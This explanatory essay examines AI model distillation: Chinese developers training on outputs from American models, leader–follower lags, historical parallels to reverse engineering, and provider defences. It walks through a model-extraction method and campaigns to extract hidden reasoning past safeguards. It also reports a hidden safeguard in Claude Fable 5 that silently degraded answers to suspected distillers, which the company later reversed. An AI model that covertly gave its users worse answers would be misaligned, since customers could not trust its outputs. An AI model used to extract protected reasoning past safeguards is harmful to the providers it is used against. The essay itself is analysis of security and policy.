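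Copying helps a follower more if it would otherwise keep falling further behind. Suppose a developer working alone gains 10 points a year while the leader gains 14. After three years, the developer has fallen 12 points further behind, or about ten months at the leader's pace, and the gap keeps growing. If it copies instead, each round of copying starts from the leader's latest public model, so its lag stops growing. Under these assumptions, distillation limits how long a lead can become but never reduces it to zero.

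### Why a steady gap is weak evidence

This model predicts a gap that stays between four and seven months for years, as do several other explanations.

Epoch AI thinks the gap between American and Chinese capabilities has stayed similar because the gap in computing power has not changed much. Ideas also spread without distillation. Researchers talk to each other, change employers and read papers, and once one company has shown that something works, others know it is worth the effort. One of Epoch AI's examples is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which a small academic team nearly reproduced within seven months from limited public information.

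A shrinking gap is also hard to interpret. According to approximate values in SCSP's chart, the best Chinese model was about 26 points behind the best American one in September 2023, 3 points behind in January 2025 and 9 points behind in November 2025. The gap was smallest when DeepSeek released R1, so at least a good deal of the narrowing came from a training method that DeepSeek developed itself.

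The gap then tripled during 2025. Yet American agencies date the campaigns by Alibaba, MiniMax and StepFun to the end of that year, and say that Moonshot's had begun by the middle of it. More distillation evidently didn't guarantee a smaller gap. Distillation may still have made the gap smaller than it would otherwise have been, but a chart shows only the actual gap. If the November gap would have been 10 points instead of 9 without distillation, then distillation shortened the lead by less than a month, and if it would have been 20, by more than nine months. SCSP acknowledges that "convergence does not establish causation", even though it argues for stronger protection of American models.

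### How a follower could still overtake

Epoch AI considers three ways for a developer with little compute to compete: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods and training on their outputs. Only the first can take it past the leader, but the other two reduce the distance it has to cover. Suppose a follower discovers a training method worth six points. It moves one point ahead if copying has kept it five points behind the leader, but it is still six behind if it started 12 behind.

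Having less compute may even encourage such discoveries. A small developer has more reason to try an unproven algorithm than a company about to start an enormous training run, which has a lot to lose if a new idea fails. DeepSeek came up with several widely admired methods this way. But the leaders can test far more ideas, and they can copy a follower's discoveries, especially when the follower publishes its methods and weights. A lead won by a single discovery might therefore last only a few months.

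More compute would be a surer way for a follower to take the lead. If copying has kept the follower close, it could pass the leader soon after gaining access to as many chips. Epoch AI thinks this is unlikely for Chinese developers in the next two or three years, because of American export controls and China's limited chip production, but is less sure about the period after that. Tang Jie, who runs Zhipu AI (also called Z.AI), has suggested that the gap between the two countries may be widening.

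Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected (not Lambert's Interconnects), suggests that a country that wants to keep a competitor behind might do well to let some distillation continue, because a student model can't become more capable than its teacher. This would work only if the competitor copied instead of doing its own research. The Chinese developers do both, and Xu expects resourceful engineers to surpass the teacher eventually.

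### How a leader could pull away

The leader can lengthen its lead by selling its models later and using them for its own research in the meantime. Anthropic delayed selling Mythos in the spring of 2026. It gave access to only 40 organisations in the United States and Britain because it feared misuse of the model's hacking ability, according to ASIS's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*.

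In the lag model, each extra month of secrecy adds a month to the lag. If private models also speed up the leader's research, each month of lag costs the follower more points:

| | Leader gains 14 points a year | Leader gains 28 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Private for 2 months (lag of 6 months) | 7 points behind | 14 points behind |
| Private for 8 months (lag of 12 months) | 14 points behind | 28 points behind |

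Epoch AI thinks the help that leading companies get from their own models has been noticeable at most so far, but expects it to become much larger within a few years. It argues that this could widen the gap even if the difference in compute stayed the same.

Followers get some of the same help once a model is on sale, since they can use it for research as well as a source of training text. MiniMax's engineers, for example, wrote software with Claude Code. But the leader has the model first and can run many more copies. Anyone who measures leads by release dates would also miss this kind of lead at first.

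### The case that Chinese developers depend on distillation

The NSA, CISA and FBI make the strongest claim, that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, and say distillation gets the companies to a frontier model much sooner and at much lower cost. According to The Tribune's *US NSA and other agencies warn China AI firms copying capabilities*, they also say it lets Chinese models keep closing the gap without the usual compute, electricity and basic research. They give no figures for the time or money saved.

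The best support for the agencies' view is how much trouble the companies took to use the American models, which suggests they couldn't easily do without them. They kept several routes to the models open at once, wrote software that switched routes when a provider blocked one, and checked the answers for signs that the provider had tampered with them.

The quantities have also grown. According to SCSP, Anthropic attributes more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June 2026 to operators affiliated with Alibaba. That six-week total is larger than the combined total it had attributed to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. At Lambert's guess of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, the exchanges would contain between 290 and 720 billion tokens, at least 14 times as many as Olmo 3's fine-tuning data. Some of them may have been ordinary programming work.

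Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* bases another argument on compute, citing a Federal Reserve analysis that gives the United States about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing power and China 14%. Seven months is a small lead for such an advantage, and distillation could help explain why. However, the article also reports that Chinese developers use data centres abroad and that, according to a senior American official, DeepSeek trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia chips. If so, the real difference in compute is smaller than the official one, which leaves less for distillation to explain. According to the article, outsiders can hardly measure how much any one campaign improved a model.

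Anthropic's claim that distillation saves time and money is about particular capabilities, not whole models. Lambert partly agrees, especially for developers that have no training set-up of their own for a skill and can buy data from the model that is best at it.

Kratsios made a narrower claim in his April memo for the White House. According to ASIS, he warned that foreign developers could use distillation to release much cheaper products that look as good as American ones "on select benchmarks". Most sceptics could accept that, but it fits poorly with the agencies' later advisory. If distillation mainly raises scores on selected tests, the real American lead is longer than the measured one, and the Chinese companies are closing less of the gap than the agencies fear.

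### The case that they could manage without it

Lambert is doubtful largely because a follower has to run its own RL. He adds in Interconnects that Chinese developers are clearly very good at this, judging by their published research.

Beren Millidge, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, grants that a stronger model's text gives a student a very good start, but argues that the large gains come afterwards, in RL with checkable answers. Without a stronger model's traces to get RL started, a developer can have its own model try each problem many times, fine-tune it on the correct attempts, and repeat. This wastes some compute, but it works. In his experience, the main difficulties in RL are building varied tasks that the model can't cheat on and checking its answers reliably, and a rival's text doesn't solve either of them.

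He also compares distillation with the Western practice of paying firms such as Scale, Surge and Mercor, which hire doctors, scientists and other experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning. In his words, Western developers distil from humans, and Chinese developers distil from Western models because it is cheaper and less trouble. China has plenty of its own experts, so it could build the same industry if it had to.

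Millidge says he doesn't know the Chinese data industry well. Xu visited most of the leading Chinese developers in 2026 and found that the industry hardly exists. One team told him it had tried Chinese data vendors and found the quality too poor to be worth the effort. Xu therefore sees distillation as a shortcut around a shortage of data. He thinks losing it would be a temporary setback, because data labelling is a low-margin business that is easy to enter, and someone will supply the data once there is demand. That seems right in the long run, but a one-year setback would be large for a developer that is only four months behind.

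Xu also expected independent companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot to need distillation most, because Alibaba, Xiaomi and ByteDance have data from their other businesses. He noted that Anthropic had not caught any of those three distilling Claude. Anthropic's later figures for Alibaba weaken his argument. Alibaba evidently wanted Claude's outputs despite having other data, although it may still need them less than the independent companies do.

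There are two examples of reasoning models trained without a stronger model's traces. DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned to reason from RL alone. According to Millidge, Microsoft claims to have done the same with a recent model, but he is moderately sceptical because reasoning traces are now all over the internet, and he doubts that Microsoft could have removed every one from its training data. The same objection applies to any attempt to repeat the experiment today, so R1-Zero, which was trained before such traces were common, is the clearer example.

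These examples show that a developer can get to good reasoning without a rival's traces, but not that it can get there as quickly, and the delay is what matters in a race. The two sides may also mean different things by "core". The agencies' evidence suggests that the accused companies routinely use text from American models to build their own, but not that their progress would stop without it, and R1-Zero is good evidence that it would continue.

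### What evidence would decide the matter

The most direct test would be to train the same base model twice with the same RL and compute, once with the rival's text and once without. Dividing the difference in private benchmark scores by 14 points a year would give the value of the text in years. DeepSeek's published experiments come close to this test for small models, where copying R1 clearly beat RL alone. Nobody has published such a comparison for a model near the frontier, and running one would be expensive. The accused developers could also settle part of the argument by publishing how many tokens from American models they used at each stage of training.

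A delay in the release of new models would provide a second kind of evidence. If all the leading companies kept their new models private for six months longer, the lag model predicts that a follower that depends on copying would fall about six months further behind, while other followers would lose no ground. A delay by only one company would be much weaker evidence, because followers could copy another company's model instead. Xu's account also implies that independent developers would lose more ground than the large technology companies.

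Single skills might provide a smaller version of this test. Anthropic held Mythos back because of its hacking ability, so followers had less chance to learn that skill from it and might be unusually far behind in it. Epoch AI puts the lag in cyber skills at six to seven months, longer than its four-month average for open-weight models overall. But the lag was about as long in furniture assembly, where no one had a reason to withhold anything. So far, the comparison gives no sign that restricted access has delayed followers further, though one model and two tests are weak evidence.

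### Whether a lead could last long enough to be decisive

In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether the first project to build a machine far more capable than people could turn its lead into a "decisive strategic advantage", enough to dominate the world. He argued that this depends on how long the lead is compared with the takeoff, the period in which the machine goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Rivals in earlier technological races were typically a few months to a few years apart. The Soviet Union, for example, tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States.

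Distillation matters most in Bostrom's intermediate case, a takeoff of months or a few years. If a takeoff lasted days, distillation would make no difference, because a training run alone takes longer. If it lasted decades, several developers would probably go through it together whether or not they copied each other. Suppose instead that it lasts six months and the leader sells each new model as soon as it is ready. A follower that copies with a four-month delay would be a third of the way through when the leader finished, while a follower twelve months behind would not have started.

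A four-month lead could still be harmful. At today's rate of progress, it amounts to about five points on Epoch AI's index. If AI systems made the leader's research ten times as fast, a follower still only four months behind would have a model 47 points weaker, a larger gap than the one between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5.

Bostrom wrote before companies sold access to their most capable models, and a follower's four-month lag depends on those sales continuing. A leader that believed it was entering a takeoff would have good reason to stop selling access. The follower could then learn nothing new from the leader's text and would have to rely on its own research and compute.

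## Why an AI product reveals more than other products do

A company can sell its best jet engine, even to a competitor, without giving away the ability to build it. The competitor can take the engine apart and measure every piece, but must still work out how to make the alloys, cast the blades and machine the parts accurately enough. Running the engine produces thrust, which is useless for building another engine. A chip buyer has much the same problem, since the calculations a chip performs don't help anyone manufacture chips.

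A closed language model stays on the developer's computers, so customers can't take it apart as they could many other products. But the text they buy from it is also the kind of material developers use to train language models, so a rival can use that text to help build a competing product.

### What the buyer of answers gets

Each answer is an example of the skill the follower wants its own model to have. If the leader's model repairs a faulty program, the customer has both the faulty program and a working correction, which together make a training example. Fine-tuning on such examples is automatic, so the follower's staff don't have to understand how the leader's model works or how the leader built it. The Stanford group that made Alpaca, for example, had no access to OpenAI's code or training data.

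The follower also chooses the questions. If it tests its own model and finds that the model is bad at spreadsheets, it can request thousands of examples of spreadsheet work from the leading model and train on them. The buyer of an engine can also run it under any conditions, but a test run only measures how well the engine performs.

All this happens online, at the prices ordinary customers pay. An example as long as those DeepSeek used to distil R1 costs about 11 cents at the $20 per million tokens assumed earlier.

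Human experts also sell examples of their skill, and a law firm can learn from a contract that a better firm has drafted. AI differs mainly in scale. A model can produce a million examples for a rival to train on, while no law firm would draft a million contracts for a competitor, and the competitor's lawyers could not read that many.

### A model that eleven queries can copy

Some simpler AI products reveal everything about themselves to a customer who asks the right questions. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, studied services from companies such as Amazon and Google that sold predictions from models hidden on their servers. One common kind of model, logistic regression, estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and converts the total into a probability.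 With ten inputs, the formula is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀x₁₀ + b))

A copier wants to know the ten weights and b, which makes eleven unknown numbers. Rearranging the formula gives

ln( p / (1 − p) ) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀x₁₀ + b

The copier picks the inputs and the service returns p, so each query produces one linear equation. Eleven suitable queries produce enough equations to solve for all eleven numbers. Tramèr and colleagues used random inputs, but the solution is easier to follow if the copier first sets every input to 0 and then sets one input at a time to 1. The probabilities here are invented:

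| Query | Probability returned | ln( p / (1 − p) ) | What the copier learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs 0 | 0.20 | −1.39 | b = −1.39 |
| Input 1 set to 1, the rest 0 | 0.50 | 0 | w₁ = 0 + 1.39 = 1.39 |
| Input 2 set to 1, the rest 0 | 0.10 | −2.20 | w₂ = −2.20 + 1.39 = −0.81 |

After eight more queries of the same kind, the copier has the entire model and never needs to pay for another prediction.

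Tramèr and colleagues tried this on models they had trained themselves, including one trained on breast cancer records with ten inputs each. For every data set with two possible outcomes, the copy agreed with the original on every case they tested. A copy took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which would have cost less than ten cents at Google's prices. The number of queries depends on the number of inputs and not on the amount of training data, so a model trained on a million records costs no more to copy than one trained on a hundred. They warned that such copying could ruin a service that relies on prediction fees to recover the cost of training.

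### Why the method fails on text

With an API that returns only text, the copier can't take even the first step, because it never sees p. It sees one word, which the model has drawn at random according to its probabilities. To estimate a probability of 0.20 with a standard error of 0.01, the copier would need

0.20 × 0.80 / 0.01² = 1,600

draws from the same starting point. The prediction services returned the figure to many decimal places in a single response.

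The equations are also much harder to solve. A language model calculates its probabilities in many layers, so the equations are nonlinear, and they contain billions of unknowns. Tramèr and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem with a small neural network of 2,225 parameters. Using 11,125 queries that each returned precise probabilities, they built a copy that agreed with the original on 99.96% of test cases. But with such a network, the solver may produce parameters that only approximate the original's behaviour.

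Someone trying to copy a closed language model may not know how many parameters it has or how its developer arranged them. Even perfect knowledge of its behaviour would not be enough to identify the weights, because different weights can produce the same output. For example, swapping two units within a layer, together with all their connections, changes the order of the weights but not the output.

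A rival doesn't need the original weights, though. Tramèr and colleagues also studied services that return only a yes or a no. Recovering the parameters of a logistic regression then took about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as before. They needed fewer queries when they trained a new model on the answers and kept asking about the cases where it was least certain. After an average of 827 queries, the new model agreed with the original on more than 99% of inputs.

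Distillation from text likewise produces a substitute for the teacher rather than a reconstruction of it. A substitute can match a logistic regression almost everywhere because the regression is so simple, but a language model's abilities are much harder to reproduce in full, as seen in the smaller models trained on R1's outputs.

### A copy that took a whole industry

The Soviet copy of the American B-29 bomber illustrates how much work remains for a rival that has a product but doesn't know how to make it. The United States had spent about $3 billion on the B-29, more than on developing the first atomic bombs. In July 1944 a damaged B-29 landed at Vladivostok after a raid on Manchuria, and the Soviets kept it. Three more soon followed, one of which crashed. By copying them, the Soviet Union could expect to get a long-range bomber in a fraction of the time it would take to design its own,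 according to Air & Space Magazine's *Made in the U.S.S.R.*

The dates in the table come from Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009):

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 July 1944 | The first B-29 lands at Vladivostok |
| June 1945 | Stalin orders the designer Andrei Tupolev to copy it |
| 28 February 1947 | The first copy, the Tu-4, leaves the factory |
| 19 May 1947 | The Tu-4 flies for the first time |
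| 3 August 1947 | Three Tu-4s fly over Moscow at an air show |

Tupolev's engineers took one bomber apart, kept another as a reference and went on flying a third. They measured, weighed and photographed every part and analysed its materials. Soviet mills could not roll aluminium to American dimensions, so the engineers had to decide for each part whether a slightly thicker or thinner sheet would be strong enough without adding too much weight. Hundreds of factories then had to learn to produce the parts, including some that nobody in the Soviet Union had made before. The remote-controlled guns, aimed by American analogue computers, were especially difficult to produce.

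Stalin demanded an exact copy because a change in one part would force changes in others. He later allowed a few exceptions, most importantly the engine. Tupolev had a good Soviet substitute for it because Soviet industry had built American engines under licence for years.

Soviet engineers took 23 months from Stalin's order to the first flight of their copy of the American B-29 bomber, even though they had several nearly complete aircraft to study. A company that trains its own model on a rival model's text can skip most of this kind of work. The student model can have a different internal design from the teacher and far fewer parameters, because training finds whatever weights make the student write similar text.

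The comparison with Soviet copying of aircraft is fair only if both copiers start with an industry of their own. The Soviet Union already had aircraft factories and experienced designers, and a rival AI developer needs chips, engineers and a base model. With these in place, fine-tuning on the leading model's outputs takes days or weeks, although a competitive model also needs further reinforcement learning.

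Copying a machine is slower than training on a model's outputs, but it teaches the copier more. Air & Space Forces Magazine credits the Tu-4, the Soviet copy of the American B-29 bomber, with modernising the entire Soviet aircraft industry, from design offices to the smallest parts suppliers. Tupolev also built a passenger version, which flew six months before the bomber did. A follower can fine-tune a model on a leader's answers without learning how the leader made its model, so this does little to prepare it to build a better one. The Chinese developers have had to gain that knowledge through their own research.

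### What imitation usually costs

*The Law and Economics of Reverse Engineering* (Samuelson and Scotchmer, 2002) finds that, across manufacturing, much of the knowledge required to make a product stays in the factory when the product goes on sale. Products that consist mainly of information reveal more of that knowledge. The paper divides copying into four stages: noticing a product worth copying, working out how its maker built it, developing and manufacturing a competing version, and bringing that version to market. Samuelson and Scotchmer think a manufacturer can usually let competitors study its products safely, because copying is slow, expensive or both.

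Distillation weakens that protection because a rival can collect the model's answers instead of working out how the leader built it, and can fine-tune on those answers instead of doing part of the development itself.

*Imitation Costs and Patents* (Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner, 1981) measured how much protection manufacturers had in practice, using figures on 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery companies. The imitator's costs included research, a prototype or pilot plant, factory equipment, and starting production and marketing. No imitator had yet appeared for 14 of the products, so the paper used the innovating companies' estimates for those.

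Mansfield reports in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that imitation cost, on average, 65% as much as the original innovation and took 70% as long. But for about half of the products, the imitator's cost was either below 40% of the innovator's or above 90%. For one product in seven, imitating cost at least as much as innovating, often because the innovator had specialised experience that its rivals lacked.

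No comparable figure exists for language models. Epoch AI estimates a several-fold saving, which would leave a follower needing perhaps 20% to 33% as much compute. That is low, though Mansfield's figures for some products were also below 40%. Epoch AI's estimate also covers only training compute, whereas Mansfield and colleagues included the imitator's research and start-up costs. Counting a follower's experiments and staff would probably bring its costs closer to those of an ordinary imitator.

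A company can sometimes profit from an invention even when it is easy to imitate. Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (2013), in *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, first published in 1987, asked 650 research managers in 130 industries how companies protect new products and processes. Managers generally thought that being first, gaining production experience, and providing good sales and service protected a new product better than patents did. Managers in 80% of industries rated sales and service above 5 out of 7, while those in only 20% rated product patents that highly. Levin and colleagues add that a head start can be profitable even where copying is quick and cheap.

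An AI developer can benefit from a head start too. It can sell a new model for several months before a comparable one appears, and customers who have built their software around it may stay afterwards. But the developer has to earn enough in those months to pay for the research, and in April 2026 Epoch AI named research costs as the main reason AI companies were not yet profitable.

The managers also believed that typically only three to five competitors could copy a major innovation. Similarly few may be able to copy the most capable AI models, since that takes a strong base model and a lot of compute. But far more people can copy some of a leader's work than could have copied a bomber, because a university group can distil a small model for a few hundred dollars.

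### What the answers leave out

Levin and colleagues found that secrecy protects manufacturing processes better than it protects products. Companies want customers to see what a new product can do, which also lets competitors study it, but they can keep the process inside the factory. Similarly, AI developers can sell a model's answers without revealing many of their most valuable secrets.

The weights are the most obvious of these. A follower that obtained them could run the leader's model, with all its abilities, without any training. Anyone can do that with an open-weight model, so publishing a model's weights gives away far more than selling access to the model.

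The follower also can't tell from the answers how the leader selected its training data, built its RL tasks or recovered from failed experiments. But it does learn that the leader's approach works, which is valuable in itself. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers produced their own within months, some with several times less training compute, as Epoch AI notes. OpenAI had hidden o1's full reasoning, so these developers had to work out much of the method themselves. Any successful product gives competitors this kind of information. Samuelson and Scotchmer explain that a copier saves money partly because it can avoid approaches that don't work.

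The model's outputs also don't reveal how the leader runs it efficiently. The leader's engineers may have found ways to serve more customers with each chip, and a follower with an equally good model would still have to find its own methods. If the follower also has fewer chips, it may be unable to serve as many customers at the same price.

Finally, a follower can study a model only after the leader has built it, and the same is true of a jet engine on sale.

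### Products that are even easier to copy

Comparing AI products with jet engines favors the claim that AI products reveal a lot, because engines are unusually hard to copy. Levin and colleagues found that guided missiles and some industrial machinery were very expensive to duplicate despite little patent protection, presumably because they are so complex. But other familiar products reveal more than a closed language model does.

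Anyone who has a film or a computer program can copy it perfectly. A pirate doesn't need to understand how the program works, which is harder to work out because companies usually sell software in a form that only machines can easily read. A drug's essential secret is its molecule. According to Mansfield, without a patent, an imitator could often identify a new drug's composition and start producing the drug quickly and at relatively low cost.

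A boat hull may be the closest physical parallel to distillation. A competitor can buy a hull, form a mould around it and cast copies without knowing anything about hull design. The copier uses the product to make another, much as a follower uses a model's answers to train its own. Some American states banned this method of copying hulls in the 1970s and 1980s. Samuelson and Scotchmer think such restrictions can make economic sense once copying becomes so cheap and easy that innovators can't recover their costs.

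AI products are therefore not unique in being easy to copy. They are more unusual in how little legal protection they have. The table gives a simplified picture of the position in the United States:

| Product | What a buyer can copy directly | What a copier still needs | Main legal protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomber or jet engine | The design of the parts | Materials, tools and manufacturing skill | Patents |
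| Chip | The circuit layout | A chip factory | A special right in the layout |
| Film or program | The whole product | Almost nothing | Copyright |
| Drug | The molecule | A way of producing it | Patents |
| Closed language model | Examples of its answers | A base model, good questions and further training | Contract terms |

### Weaker legal protection

A patent gives an inventor exclusive rights for up to twenty years in exchange for publishing how the invention works. Patents rarely keep competitors away completely. Mansfield reports that 60% of the successful patented products in his study had imitators within four years. But patents protect drugs better than almost anything else. They raised the cost of imitating drugs by about 30%, compared with about 7% for electronics and machinery.

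Levin and colleagues suggest that patents work well for chemical products because it is easy to check whether two molecules are identical. It is much harder to show that one language model is a copy of another. The follower's model has different weights, and it may have picked up the leader's phrases from the web. A patent on the leader's training method probably wouldn't help, since a follower can train on the leader's answers without using that method.

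Chip designers once faced a problem much like the one AI developers face now. By the early 1980s, competitors could copy a chip's layout so quickly that the original designer struggled to recover its costs, and Congress created a special right for layouts in 1984. The law lets a competitor copy a layout to study it and use what it learns in a new chip, provided the competitor does some design work of its own. A similar rule for AI would be difficult to apply because a court would have to decide how much original work is enough. A student model always differs somewhat from its teacher, and the accused Chinese developers add a great deal of their own training.

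Copyright offers little help because of the human-authorship rule that Tiwari pointed out, so providers rely mainly on their terms of use.

American courts have sometimes enforced contracts of this kind. Samuelson and Scotchmer cite a Texas case in which a company had agreed not to take apart a competitor's magnetic oilfield tool, and a case in which a seed company's bag labels prohibited buyers from using its corn seed for breeding or research. A buyer can use corn seed, like a model's answers, for its ordinary purpose or to develop a competing product, and the seller wants to allow only the ordinary use. But buyers may still be able to avoid such terms by going through a reseller.

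Trade secret law protects a company only against people who obtain or use its secret improperly. A competitor may lawfully discover a secret by studying a product it bought honestly on the open market. Obtaining a secret by deceit is improper, so a court might care more about a rival's use of fake accounts than about the training itself.

To win a trade secrets case, providers would have to show that the answers a rival systematically extracted count as trade secrets, which Just Security calls a "novel question". It suggests that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a law against unauthorised access to computers, may be a better fit where developers used fraudulent credentials. Under either law, the United States would find it hard to enforce criminal charges against people in China. Benjamin Jensen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, recommended in May 2025 that Congress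 make it a crime to intentionally distil a model in breach of its terms of service.

Stronger protection would also have drawbacks. Competitors that study each other's products can lower prices and make improvements, so Samuelson and Scotchmer warn against restricting the practice too readily. Levin and colleagues give the example of the semiconductor industry, which progressed rapidly in the 1950s and 1960s as companies built on each other's work, and might not have done so under strong intellectual property rights. AI developers also build on each other's work. A general ban on training on a competitor's outputs would protect the leaders' income but also affect the start-ups and research groups that rely on the practice.

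## How far the leak can be narrowed while the model is on sale

Because the law protects a model's answers only weakly, AI developers have turned to technical and commercial defences. But text that does a job well is also good training material. When Claude fixes a faulty program, the fix is useful both to the customer and for training a student model because it is correct. A provider that made its answers useless for training would usually make them useless to buyers as well.

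A provider can exploit some differences between customers and distillers (here, companies that distil without permission). A customer mostly wants the answer, while a distiller also wants the reasoning behind it and usually needs far more responses. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body of leading AI developers, explains that a student model's abilities depend partly on how many outputs its developer can get from the teacher model and on the compute available for training. The provider can't limit the distiller's compute, so most defences aim to reduce the number or value of the outputs.

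### Finding distillers among the customers

Account checks burden ordinary customers the least. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise American developers to look for new accounts that immediately run at maximum usage, subscriptions with unusually heavy use for their type, and traffic on the scale of a large company's. They also want model providers, cloud platforms and resellers to compare their records, since a campaign spread over several of them may look small to each.

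A single request rarely identifies a distiller. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* lists repetition, similar wording, payment methods and the timing of requests as signs that link accounts to one campaign. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*, OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts every week and shares what it learns with other providers. Those weekly totals suggest that bans alone don't end the campaigns, because new accounts keep appearing.

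Detection works best against the largest campaigns. A follower that wants 100 billion tokens has to sustain heavy traffic for a long time, which is hard to disguise. One that wants a few thousand responses looks much like a company comparing models before it buys one, and Muennighoff and colleagues needed only 1,000 traces to train s1. Detection also reduces customers' privacy, since the provider has to monitor their requests.

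### Hiding the reasoning

Lambert suspects in Interconnects that Google quickly went from showing Gemini's reasoning traces to hiding them because it feared distillation. Customers can no longer read the traces to see where an answer went wrong.

Hiding the reasoning is hard because a model needs its earlier reasoning to continue a long task. Anthropic therefore sends the reasoning to the customer in encrypted form, and the customer's software returns it with the next request. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a newer check that makes the API accept this encrypted reasoning only with the unaltered conversation that produced it. The check is meant to stop distillers from obtaining the reasoning in readable form. It first applied to API accounts created since 31 August 2026, where Anthropic sees the most abuse, and it covers all API accounts on the newer Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

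Some legitimate developers have to rewrite their software as a result. Many programs shorten the older parts of a long conversation, or add and remove tools halfway through, and these changes now cause an error. Anthropic offers other ways to make the common changes. Developers can also let the API discard the affected reasoning, but without it the model may write many more tokens, which the developer pays for.

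OpenAI used automated attackers to test how well it protects its models' hidden reasoning. Attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026. For reasoning from the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. The old figures show that keeping reasoning off the screen had given little protection against a determined attacker. At the new rate of 0.2%, a million attempts would still yield 2,000 traces, but that many attempts would be hard for the provider to miss. Hiding reasoning and checking accounts therefore protect more together than either does alone.

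OpenAI also studied what a student model misses when it can't see the teacher's reasoning. It trained two copies of the same pretrained model on a teacher's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One copy saw the teacher's exact reasoning, and the other saw what a customer sees (final responses, reasoning summaries and tool use). After supervised fine-tuning, the copy with the exact reasoning usually did better. After further RL training, it did better only when both could use the most computing tested, and the other copy did better with less computing, according to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*.

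OpenAI concludes that protecting the reasoning can limit how much hacking ability a student model acquires. But the same results suggest that a follower with a good RL programme may lose little from that protection, at least in these subjects. This is consistent with Allouah and colleagues' results with summaries.

### What Anthropic reported in October 2026

On 12 October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* quotes a more exact claim, that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens.

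Anthropic combined three measures, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. It restricted how reasoning could move between accounts, added a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract reasoning, and imposed bans, usage caps and charges on persistent offenders. It banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after a campaign began.

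A cut of this size could still leave a lot of text. Anthropic had attributed 28.8 million exchanges in six weeks to operators affiliated with Alibaba, or 290 to 720 billion tokens by Lambert's guess at their length. Cutting that by 90% would leave 29 to 72 billion tokens, and cutting it by 99% would leave 3 to 7 billion, whereas DeepSeek distilled R1 into its students with about 4 billion. (Only part of the original total would have been reasoning, so the true remainder is probably smaller.)

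Having fewer traces hurts some student models more than others. The small OpenThoughts students kept improving with more traces, but the larger s1 student did almost as well with 1,000 well-chosen traces as with 59,000. A follower with a strong base model might therefore need only a small fraction of the text it used to collect.

Anthropic measured these figures itself, on its own platform. KultureGeek points out that they haven't been independently audited and don't show that the distillers gave up or stayed away from other providers. The figures also include reasoning tokens, so final answers may have fallen by much less. Anthropic also can't count extraction it doesn't notice. As a hypothetical example, say it originally saw 95 of every 100 extracted tokens. If those 95 fell by 99% and the unseen 5 stayed the same, the true reduction would be 94%, and about six times as many tokens would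 remain as the measured figure implies. According to the French technology site Clubic, Anthropic acknowledges that it doesn't know how long the defences will hold against new techniques.

To get this result, Anthropic turned away several trillion tokens of paid traffic. Each trillion would have brought in at most $20 million at the earlier assumed price of $20 per million tokens. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for some blocked requests, even when Claude wrote no answer. If 90% of a distiller's requests fail and each costs as much as a successful one, every usable response costs ten times the normal price. The text needed to distil R1 would then cost $800,000 instead of $80,000, which a large company could still afford.

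Innocent customers sometimes pay as well. Anthropic gives a false positive rate of less than 0.1%, meaning that the classifier wrongly blocks fewer than one legitimate request in a thousand. That is low, but programming tools send a great many requests. At exactly 0.1%, with errors falling at random, someone who sent 700 requests would have a

1 − 0.999⁷⁰⁰ = 50%

chance of at least one wrongful block. In practice the errors probably fall repeatedly on the same people, such as researchers who study how models reason.

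Even a classifier with a low error rate can block mostly innocent requests if distillers are rare. If distillers send 1% of all requests and the classifier catches 90% of those, about one blocked request in ten is innocent. If they send only one request in 10,000, with the same error rates, more than nine blocked requests in ten are innocent. So as Anthropic drives distillers away, ordinary customers bear a larger share of the blocks and the resulting charges.

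### Giving suspected distillers worse answers

The NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend subtly altering responses to suspected distillers so that the text is less useful as training data. Distillers whose requests are blocked know that the provider has noticed them, but they may not detect altered answers. The drawback is that a wrongly suspected customer is also unaware of the change and may put a degraded answer into a program or a report. If the request were blocked instead, the customer could complain or try another product.

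In June 2026, researchers and competitors objected to a hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5 that degraded answers to suspected distillation requests. They said it could corrupt evaluations and legitimate development work. According to AI Brief's *Anthropic reverses Claude Fable's invisible anti-distillation guardrail* (2026), Anthropic apologised and agreed to send such requests openly to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, although it said invisible safeguards were easier to target narrowly.

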